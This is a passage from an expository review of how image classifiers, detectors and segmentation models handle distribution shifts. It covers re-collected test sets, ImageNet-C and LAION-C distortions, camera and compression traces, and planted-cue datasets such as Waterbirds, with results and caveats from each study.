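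Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including seven distribution shifts made of unaltered photographs or video frames. Standard ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$) and accuracy on ObjectNet very well ($r^2 = 0.95$). Most models trained specifically for robustness scored close to what their standard accuracy predicted, and accuracy on synthetic distortions was at best a weak predictor of success on unaltered photographs.

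The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and even their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for several trained on a billion Instagram images, but −0.23 points for one trained on 300 million images from Google. Training on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training set lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, and removing classes did not change it either. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, although subsets of ImageNet cannot show what happens with much larger collections.

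The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, where extra data raised effective robustness by up to 29.1 points. CLIP later scored well above the baseline on several test sets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces CLIP's advantage to the kind of data it was trained on. Effective robustness is limited as a test for shortcuts, though, because its baseline comes from other networks. If all of them rely on grass to the same degree, every one will have an effective robustness of zero.

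A model can also gain effective robustness while its accuracy on the shifted images falls. Two of the tests by Taori and colleagues use neighbouring video frames, which are about as close to a counterfactual pair as ordinary footage allows. A model is marked correct only if it classifies every frame correctly in a short run around the chosen one. On the first of these tests, classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, that training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with standard training.

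### Other reasons for a drop

Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which accuracy falls with no cues involved at all. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s - \tau)$ for an image of difficulty $\tau$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Average accuracy is then

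$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average, every classifier loses accuracy, and the old and new scores fall on a straight line when rescaled with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse normal CDF. Recht and colleagues offer this only as a plausible illustration, but it shows that a shared drop along a straight line is not evidence of a shared shortcut.

Small differences in how people choose images can make a test set harder. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers picked each photograph as an example of its class, and built three versions of the new test set from the same pool. They checked the labels in all three by hand.

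| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares estimated for ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Require a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest shares in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. A low share may mean that the label is ambiguous, since many ImageNet classes have no exact definition, or that the object is hard to make out, and we can't tell which from the share alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues (2020), who estimate that the true drop on ImageNetV2 is below 3.6 points. If that is right, most of the reported drop came from an imperfect match between the two sets of images.

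Framing matters even more on ObjectNet. ImageNet photographs tend to show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet scenes are cluttered. Borji drew boxes around the named objects in the 18,574 images that share a class with ImageNet and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole images, and 20 to 30 points higher than the whole-image results from Borji's own code. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Overall accuracy was still much lower than on ImageNet.

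Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger and removes other objects that a classifier might reasonably have named, so the gain does not show that the backgrounds had misled the classifiers. Borji also found that many ObjectNet images are hard even for people, and that people and models tend to find the same ones hard. This suggests capability failures, or photographs that show little.

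Cropping also gives mixed results for the camera traps. On whole images, Beery and colleagues found error rates of 19.1% at familiar places and 41.0% at new ones. With the images cropped to the animal, the rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping roughly halves the gap in percentage points, but errors are still more than twice as common at new places. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. Other possible causes include the lighting, the angle, the vegetation left inside the crop and the flash, which is infrared in some traps and white in others.

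The camera-trap study is the best evidence among these sets that surroundings matter, because its photographs show the same kinds of animal in the same region. It shows that something about a place affects the network's answers, but not that the network uses the background as a cue.

### Images chosen because a model failed

Classifiers score low on ImageNet-A partly because of how Hendrycks and colleagues built the set. They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, and 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter. A limit on repeats of the same mistake reduced these to 1,452, and the final set has 80. A score of 2% on such images is very weak evidence of how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general.

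The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, while above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on ImageNet-A may therefore mean only that newer networks make different mistakes from ResNet-50.

The filter keeps misclassified images whatever the cause of the error. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates and saw errors that suggest shortcuts, such as classifiers associating feeders with hummingbirds or snow with shovels. But classifiers also mistook a swimming alligator for a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, and no obvious misleading cue explains those errors. Patterns noticed among failures are reasonable hypotheses, but testing them also requires images that classifiers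 get right, for instance photographs of shovels without snow.

CounterAnimal has a comparison group, but Wang and colleagues chose both groups by the accuracy of one CLIP model. That model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0% between the groups, which is bound to overstate the effect because some differences between backgrounds will have been due to chance. Models that share neither its design nor its training data lost between 9.4 and 21.0 points. Larger models lost less. More training data did not reliably help, but better-filtered data did. One CLIP design lost 16.0 points after training on two billion loosely filtered image-text pairs, and 9.4 points after training on about a billion carefully selected ones.

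Wang and colleagues also found that the backgrounds affected classifiers trained on ImageNet less than CLIP, and concluded that these classifiers are more robust to them. The selection method would tend to produce this result anyway, since it was based on the weaknesses of a CLIP model rather than those of an ImageNet classifier.

The animal's pose can also change along with the background. The CLIP model used for selection recognized 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees, but a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and one in a tree usually has them folded. Pose also differs between flamingos in water, the easy background, and those in the sky, the hard one. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that another CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, while the proportion the paper attributes to the background was nearly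 the same in both groups. That attribution depends on the paper's own method for locating the image regions behind an answer, which could be wrong. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that background cues cannot be the sole cause of the gaps. The average drop therefore does not measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, although the polar bears remain a plausible case of a shortcut.

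### Other reasons for a success

High scores need the same scrutiny, because sketches are a distribution shift for a classifier trained on photographs but perhaps not for one trained on much of the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for near copies of test images. They found near copies of 3.1% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas the ImageNet training set had near copies of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized up to 69% of the sketches that had copies there but only 35% of those without similar counterparts.

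To test how much the overlap between training images and test sketches matters, researchers removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did, about 8.3 million of 201 million. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the removal. The researchers would expect an ImageNet-trained classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary images to score about 14%. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

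The removal left many other sketches in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure might delete similar sketches of dogs but keep all the sketches of cats, so the model would still learn what sketches look like. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 6.4% of the images left after a similar removal for six test sets, about 12 million, were renditions.

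They therefore labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION. CLIP models trained only on these images did noticeably worse on renditions. The natural collection is smaller than the full one, but earlier work found that size alone had little effect on effective robustness, so the missing renditions are the more likely cause. The two results are compatible because CLIP can recognize a sketch without having seen that sketch or a very similar one, even though much of its success with sketches depends on having seen other sketches in training.

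*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) adds evidence from controlled mixtures of image styles. Training CLIP on more styles helped it with an unseen one, and clip art and paintings helped most with sketches. CLIP still did worse than a model that had seen similar examples of the tested classes.

Because of this overlap, sketches are a familiar style to CLIP, and its score on them does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The overlap does not make CLIP's answers wrong or its rule a shortcut, and recognizing sketches is a useful ability.

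### Traces of the camera and the file

Photographs also carry cues that people cannot see. Lenses, sensors, camera settings and JPEG compression all leave faint patterns in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Without changing the encoders, they trained a simple classifier for each one to identify from those numbers how an image had been processed. With encoders trained on captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could tell six levels of JPEG compression apart with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

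Identifying the camera's maker was harder but still possible. People photograph different subjects with different cameras, so Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each image to hide the subject. Guessing among the nine makers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with some.

An encoder could register such traces and still be just as useful, so Ramos and colleagues also took 730 pairs of photographs, using a recent smartphone and an older digital camera to capture each scene from the same angle. This design comes much closer to a counterfactual pair than any of the six sets above, because the scene stays the same while the camera changes. Encoders had to find a photograph's twin in a collection. They did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query, and one encoder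 fell from almost perfect to below 85%. Encoders trained without labels or captions were the least affected by compression and other processing, perhaps because their training distorts images heavily.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this sensitivity. They found that, among web images with camera data, pictures captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a trace of the lens can help predict the caption. To test whether such links produce the sensitivity, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its training images followed the assignment. As the link grew strong, a ResNet-50 trained on the images did worse on the original test photographs but better on test photographs compressed according to the same scheme, as a model relying on a shortcut would.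 The network also became more sensitive to traces of resizing and of the camera's maker, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

The links in unmodified data are much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and classes is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet set and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but their training also differed slightly in other ways. A better controlled comparison used three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images each, chosen to have weaker, natural or stronger links between topic and camera settings. Training on the set with stronger links consistently made networks more easily distracted by the type of camera.

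Reducing this sensitivity can also improve scores on the older tests. When Stojnić and colleagues added colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of a ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These changes also discourage reliance on visible colour and fine texture, which many renditions lack, so reduced sensitivity to camera traces may explain only part of the gain. A more specific method adds one layer to a finished encoder and trains that layer to hide JPEG settings. It improved many encoders on the same tests, especially the most sensitive ones, but sometimes made less sensitive ones worse.

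Stojnić and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much such traces affect existing benchmarks. They are a concern for the sets above because ObjectNet's photographs come from a phone app, while ImageNet's come from Flickr uploads of the 2000s, and a camera trap in a new place is also a different camera. Generated images have the same problem. Networks trained on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same JPEG settings, were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

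## Tests that distort photographs

Unlike a new photograph, a distorted copy of a photograph differs from the original only in the distortion. If a model names the cow in the original but not in the copy, the distortion caused the error. But the distortion usually has little to do with the suspected shortcut. For example, blurring a photograph of a cow on a pasture doesn't remove the pasture, which the model may be using to identify the cow.

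### How ImageNet-C measures robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage and ran each at five strengths on ImageNet's ordinary test images, producing 75 damaged copies of every photograph.

| Group | Distortions |
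|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these distortions, because this would make a network look more robust than it is. They supply four extra distortions for use during development.

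The main score is the mean corruption error. Let $e_f(c,s)$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under distortion $c$ at strength $s$. The corruption error for that distortion is

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c,1) + \dots + e_f(c,5)}{e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,1) + \dots + e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,5)}$$

and the mean corruption error is the average over all 15. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, adjusts for the fact that fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does.

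Suppose AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of foggy images wrong at the five strengths, and a newer network gets 30%, 42%, 52%, 64% and 77% wrong. The sums are 350 and 265, so the newer network's corruption error is 265/350, or 76%. Part of that advantage comes from the newer network being better on clear images too. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on clear images from each of its five foggy error rates. If the errors on clear images are 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, the sums become 130 and 145, and the relative score is 112%. Fog therefore raises the newer network's error more than AlexNet's, even though the newer network still makes fewer mistakes in fog.

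The real results followed this pattern. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a relative score of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the progress since AlexNet and that robustness itself had barely changed.

Scores have improved greatly since then. Lower scores are better on ImageNet-C, and *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image encoder trained without labels, reports 19.6 for the encoder and 24.1 for its predecessor.

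The averaging hides some things. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven strengths of the contrast distortion and found that the ranking of models changed with the strength. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that dividing by one network's errors only replaces an arbitrary scale with that network's quirks. They propose measuring a distortion by how much it hurts people:

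$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies, on a logit scale, for distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for the undistorted ones. They applied this formula to an existing collection of human answers covering 65 combinations of distortion and strength. In 11 of the 65, people did not do significantly better than chance. We can conclude little from a model's failure on such images, because they may no longer show anything recognizable.

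### Distortions that web images already contain

ImageNet-C tests how a model handles unfamiliar distortions only if the model wasn't trained on images that contain them. That was a fair assumption for networks trained on ImageNet alone. But people often upload blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures, so a training set of hundreds of millions of web images contains most of these distortions, just as it contains sketches. Training on such a set unintentionally breaks Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test distortions.

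The problem can arise on ImageNet too. Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that some methods of altering training images worked well on ImageNet-C only because the alterations resembled its distortions. They built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), whose ten distortions look as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes this and other successors, including ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the depth of a scene to make effects such as fog more realistic. Researchers still use all three sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports results on them for a 100-class version of ImageNet.

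In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | What the program does to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a patch of another photograph that has a similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, slanted strokes in the local average colour |
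| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes |
| Stickers | Scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid |

Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues applied the distortions to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and bottle, producing 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models on the full set and two VLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of 48,000. Newer models have since replaced both VLMs.

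The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence that its dataset is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The first is a search of the LAION web collection for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, which easily found similar images. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's distortions are familiar, but it does not measure how common they are or show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from the web, where photomosaics and glitch art also circulate.

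Second, models that score about equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C, and most do worse. This is weak evidence of novelty because Li and colleagues made LAION-C difficult by design, setting the top strength of each distortion so that either people or one standard model would do no better than chance.

The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two image collections' features inside a network. The distance from the LAION collection is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, although the distance would also rise if a familiar distortion became stronger.

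Distorted photographs still contain some information that indicates the class, though not necessarily in the object itself. When Li and colleagues trained one large model on distorted ImageNet photographs, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers.

### People and models on LAION-C

To collect human results for comparison, Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each sat in a darkened cabin and classified 600 distorted photographs, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each photograph appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each person saw two of the six distortions, after practising on different ones.

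| Distortion | Highest model score | Best person | Average person | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 23.4% |
| Average of all six | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% | 19.9% |

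The best model overall, a very large network called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The 55.2% for the best person is an average of the top scores of different people rather than one person's result. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's score.

EVA's overall lead comes entirely from three of the six distortions, where it averages 77.2% and the best people average 46.5%. On the other three, Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical lines, the best people are ahead, with 64.0% to EVA's 57.7%. Only about six people saw each distortion, and a score from 300 images has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the small gaps in the first three rows of the table could easily be chance, but the gaps in the next three rows are far too large to be.

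The result overturns the older view that people handle damaged images much better than any network does. It is also better evidence of general robustness than a high score on ImageNet-C, because models have had less opportunity to learn these distortions. But it is weak evidence that the models understand a scene. The task was to choose one of 16 broad labels, and the right label never changed between a photograph and its distorted copies. By the working definition used here, a model must also change its answer when the relevant part of the scene changes, and LAION-C does not test that. The models and people also made mistakes on largely different images, which suggests that they reached their answers in different ways.

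### Whether synthetic distortions predict real conditions

Adding synthetic snow to photographs is much easier than waiting to photograph real snow, so it would be useful if a model that works well on synthetic snow also worked well on real snow. The results of two large studies seem to conflict on whether this kind of robustness carries over.

Taori and colleagues tested whether ImageNet classifiers with high effective robustness to distortions also had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set. Among models trained for robustness or on extra data, the correlation was only 0.24. Performance on some individual distortions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated better with performance on new photographs than the average across distortions did, but models trained on those distortions gained little effective robustness on new photographs.

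In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C distortions at middle strength, and on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored the models by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes.

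| Real scenes | Distortion | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| All of ACDC | Average of all 15 | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Frost | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Night | Brightness | 0.270 |

The two headline figures, 0.24 and 0.759, do not measure the same thing. Taori and colleagues correlate what is left after accounting for accuracy on ordinary images, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores. A good model tends to score well on everything, which is enough to produce a high raw correlation. The partial correlation shows how much this could matter:

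$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose models' scores on distorted images and their scores in real bad weather each had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on clear images. A raw correlation of 0.759 between the first two would then leave a partial correlation of about 0.01 after controlling for scores on clear images. The 0.87 is invented, so this example shows only that the strong raw correlation could come entirely from the models' general quality. Raw scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 would probably also correlate strongly, since ordinary accuracy predicts scores on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks with similar clean errors have similar corruption errors.

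The studies also use different real images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs taken in ordinary conditions, and there is no particular reason to expect resistance to noise to help with those. ACDC contains the kind of damage that the programs imitate. The studies are therefore compatible, but neither tests the most important question, whether extra robustness to synthetic weather predicts extra robustness to real weather among models that do equally well on clear days.

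Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models. This is reasonable for roughly ranking segmentation models, but too strong for any particular condition. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, and synthetic snow was the best predictor of all even though it looks unlike real snow. A distortion's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which real condition it predicts. The weak result for night is plausible because night driving involves headlights, glare and deep shadow as well as a change in brightness.

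*Failure or Drift?* (2026) examines the same question in systems that track a moving camera and map its surroundings. An early error in these systems affects later position estimates, so the study compares how methods fail and how they rank on synthetic and real footage, without expecting equal errors on the two.

### Object detectors

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards accurate boxes as well as correct names. The standard test images come from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, and COCO-C applies the ImageNet-C distortions to these images.

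*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests 61 detectors on the original 15 distortions and a set of depth-based ones. Its main measure of robustness is a detector's lowest mAP under any distortion at middle strength. This was very low for every detector, chiefly because almost all failed under two kinds of motion blur and one kind of fog from the depth-based set. The measure leaves out scores under most other distortions, which were reasonable, though still well below those on clear images. Detectors that did better on clear images also tended to have higher worst-case scores. All the distortions are synthetic, so these results cannot show whether the detectors would fail in real fog.

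*Differences in Detection* (2026) found that moderate Gaussian noise still badly affected a detector whose image encoder was designed to be robust. The noise also led the detector to find some objects it had missed in the clear image, and a single average would hide these opposing effects.

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses 6,782 unaltered images of COCO's object types, collected from the internet. One group shows real rain, snow and fog, and the other five show paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 37.4 mean average precision (mAP) on COCO but averaged only 16.4 on COCO-O, with 25.1 in bad weather and 9.8 on sketches.

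COCO-O also provides a small test of whether robustness to distortions carries over to natural images. Giving the training images new artistic styles, which had already helped against COCO-C's distortions, raised Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its score on COCO by 0.7 points. Much of COCO-O is art, so the gain may come from familiarity with artistic styles rather than the kind of transfer that Taori and colleagues rarely found for classifiers. Training another detector to resist adversarial changes lowered its COCO-O score from 18.7 to 13.7.

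Detectors now do much better on these images. A detector built on the encoder in *DINOv3* scores 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues had warned that large-scale training may include images like those in COCO-O, so the gap may have closed for either of the two reasons that could explain CLIP's success with sketches.

### What tolerance of damage says about shortcuts

In the invented test of cows and horses, if blur reduced the share of photographs with a clearly visible animal from 80% to 40%, the accuracy of Rule A, which uses the animal, would fall from 90% to 70%. Rule B, which uses the ground, would stay at 95% because a blurred field is still green, so the shortcut would do better on a test of robustness to blur.

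The Stickers images may be a real case of this. At the highest strength, the patches hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the visible parts of the background. That is sensible when almost nothing else is left, and a person might also guess "boat" from a strip of water. But we can't tell from the score whether a model uses the background only when it has to or also relies on it in clear photographs.

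Distortion can also damage a shortcut cue more than the intended one. Noise, for example, disrupts fine texture but leaves an animal's outline fairly clear. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding stylized images to a ResNet-50's training data, which makes texture a less useful guide, lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%. This fits the idea that relying on texture causes some of the errors, though more varied training images might have helped for other reasons.

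Wrong answers are more informative when the distortion adds its own cues, as the patches in Mosaic and Stickers do. GPT-4o labelled one mosaic of a fruit as "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. Its mistakes on Stickers also typically came from the contents of the patches. These errors suggest that it followed local details at the expense of the whole image. If a model misses a cow in a uniformly blurred photograph, the error doesn't indicate which cues it relied on, because blur damages the cow and the grass together. Blurring only the cow, and then only the grass, would reveal much more about which of them the model needs.

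## Tests that plant or swap a single cue

Researchers can test which cue a model relies on by planting a cue in its training images or by altering one in its test images. To plant a cue, they make it go with the right answer during training, then test the network on images where the cue no longer matches the right answer. This shows which cue a network relies on when several would work. But the researchers choose how strongly the cue is linked to the answer, so the result does not show how often networks pick up such cues from ordinary photographs. Altering a cue in the test images shows whether an existing model relies on it, provided that the researchers guess right about which cue to alter.

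### Waterbirds

The best-known set with a planted cue is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land ones show forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

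Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on these images until it classified all of them correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighted to match the mix in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the images, the average was 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A Waterbirds score depends heavily on how the network was trained, which helps explain why different studies report such different baselines. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the largest error, and it requires a background label for every training image. It raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% with full training and from 6.7% to 86.0% with a single pass.

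Every bird in Waterbirds is pasted onto its background, even when that background is its usual one. Rough edges and odd lighting therefore occur in all four groups and cannot easily explain the accuracy gap between them. The labels are a bigger problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. A network that correctly classifies one of these as a landbird is marked wrong, so worst-group accuracy may understate how well networks recognize the birds.

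### Training sets in which the cues always agree

In Waterbirds, the 5% of training images whose background doesn't match the bird give a network some evidence that the background is an unreliable cue. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removed these images, so that bird and background predicted the training labels equally well. An ensemble of two ordinary networks trained on the remaining images reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%.

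Lee and colleagues instead trained one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads learned the training labels. The network also saw unlabelled images that included the unusual combinations, and on these, training pushed the answers of the two heads towards statistical independence. Mere disagreement would not have been enough, since a head that always gives the opposite answer to the other relies on the same cue. The method therefore minimizes the mutual information between the answers $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$:

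$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big)$$

The mutual information between the two heads' answers is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. Ideally, one head relies on the bird and the other on the background. Lee and colleagues then obtained labels for 16 of the images on which the heads disagreed most, and kept the head that got more of them right. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%.

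The network could evidently learn to recognize the birds, so the 34.8% was mostly not a capability failure. But the training images could not show which head was right, so the method used the 16 labels to choose it. The method also needs unlabelled images in which the link between bird and background is broken.

### Which cues networks prefer

Researchers can also rank cues by how readily networks adopt them, using training images in which the cues agree. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used simple coloured shapes sorted into three classes. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same class. The test images mixed these properties freely, and the researchers counted how often a network's answers matched the class indicated by each property. A network that uses only colour will match colour every time and each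 other property a third of the time, by chance.

A fully connected network and a vision transformer (ViT) relied almost entirely on colour. A ViT divides an image into patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer. A small ResNet also preferred colour, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The preferences were much the same across ten random starts, and when colour no longer indicated the class, the networks preferred size. Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

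In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) compared six properties of a handwritten digit on a grey background: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. They trained a network to name one property, such as shape, on images where a second property always matched it, then tested the network on images where the two did not match. They repeated this for all 30 ordered pairs of properties. ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for every other property but never used texture as one.

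The two rankings are compatible, because position gave no information about the class in the experiment with coloured shapes. But a ranking depends on how researchers divide each property into classes, and Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that their choices were arbitrary. In their control experiment, where no other property agreed with the one to be named, ResNet-18 was right at least 99% of the time for the other five properties but only 62% of the time for texture, where guessing would give 33%. The chosen textures were hard to tell apart, so the result is poor evidence about textures such as fur or feathers. The control also separates shortcuts from capability failures, because it measures how well a network can do each task when no shortcut is available.

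Including a small share of exceptions in training often removed the shortcut. ResNet-18 named the shape correctly in 0% of the conflict images when hue always agreed with shape in training, but in 98% when 5% of the training images broke that link. Results on Waterbirds are much worse with the same share of exceptions. One likely reason is that 5% of Waterbirds is only about 240 images, while 5% of the 43,740 digit images is about 2,200. Digits are also much easier to tell apart than birds.

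For most properties in the matching experiment with digits, exceptions for one class did not help networks with another. Eulig and colleagues give an example of how such help could work. School buses are always yellow but cars come in many colours, so a network could learn from cars that colour is a poor guide to shape, and then recognize a red bus.

### Architecture and learning rate

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted a cruder cue, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels whose position indicated the class. They added it to every training image in four simple datasets (two of digits, one of clothing and one of small photographs of objects). They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ViTs, and tested each with and without the squares. All were nearly perfect with the squares and much worse without them. ViTs lost the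 most accuracy and convolutional networks the least.

This ranking of architectures is uncertain. ViTs usually need more data than convolutional networks, so they may have relied on the square because the objects were harder for them to learn. Training the same networks on images without squares would test this. A test image without a square also removes the shortcut instead of making it indicate a wrong answer, so it is not a conflict image. It also differs from the training images, which all had a square.

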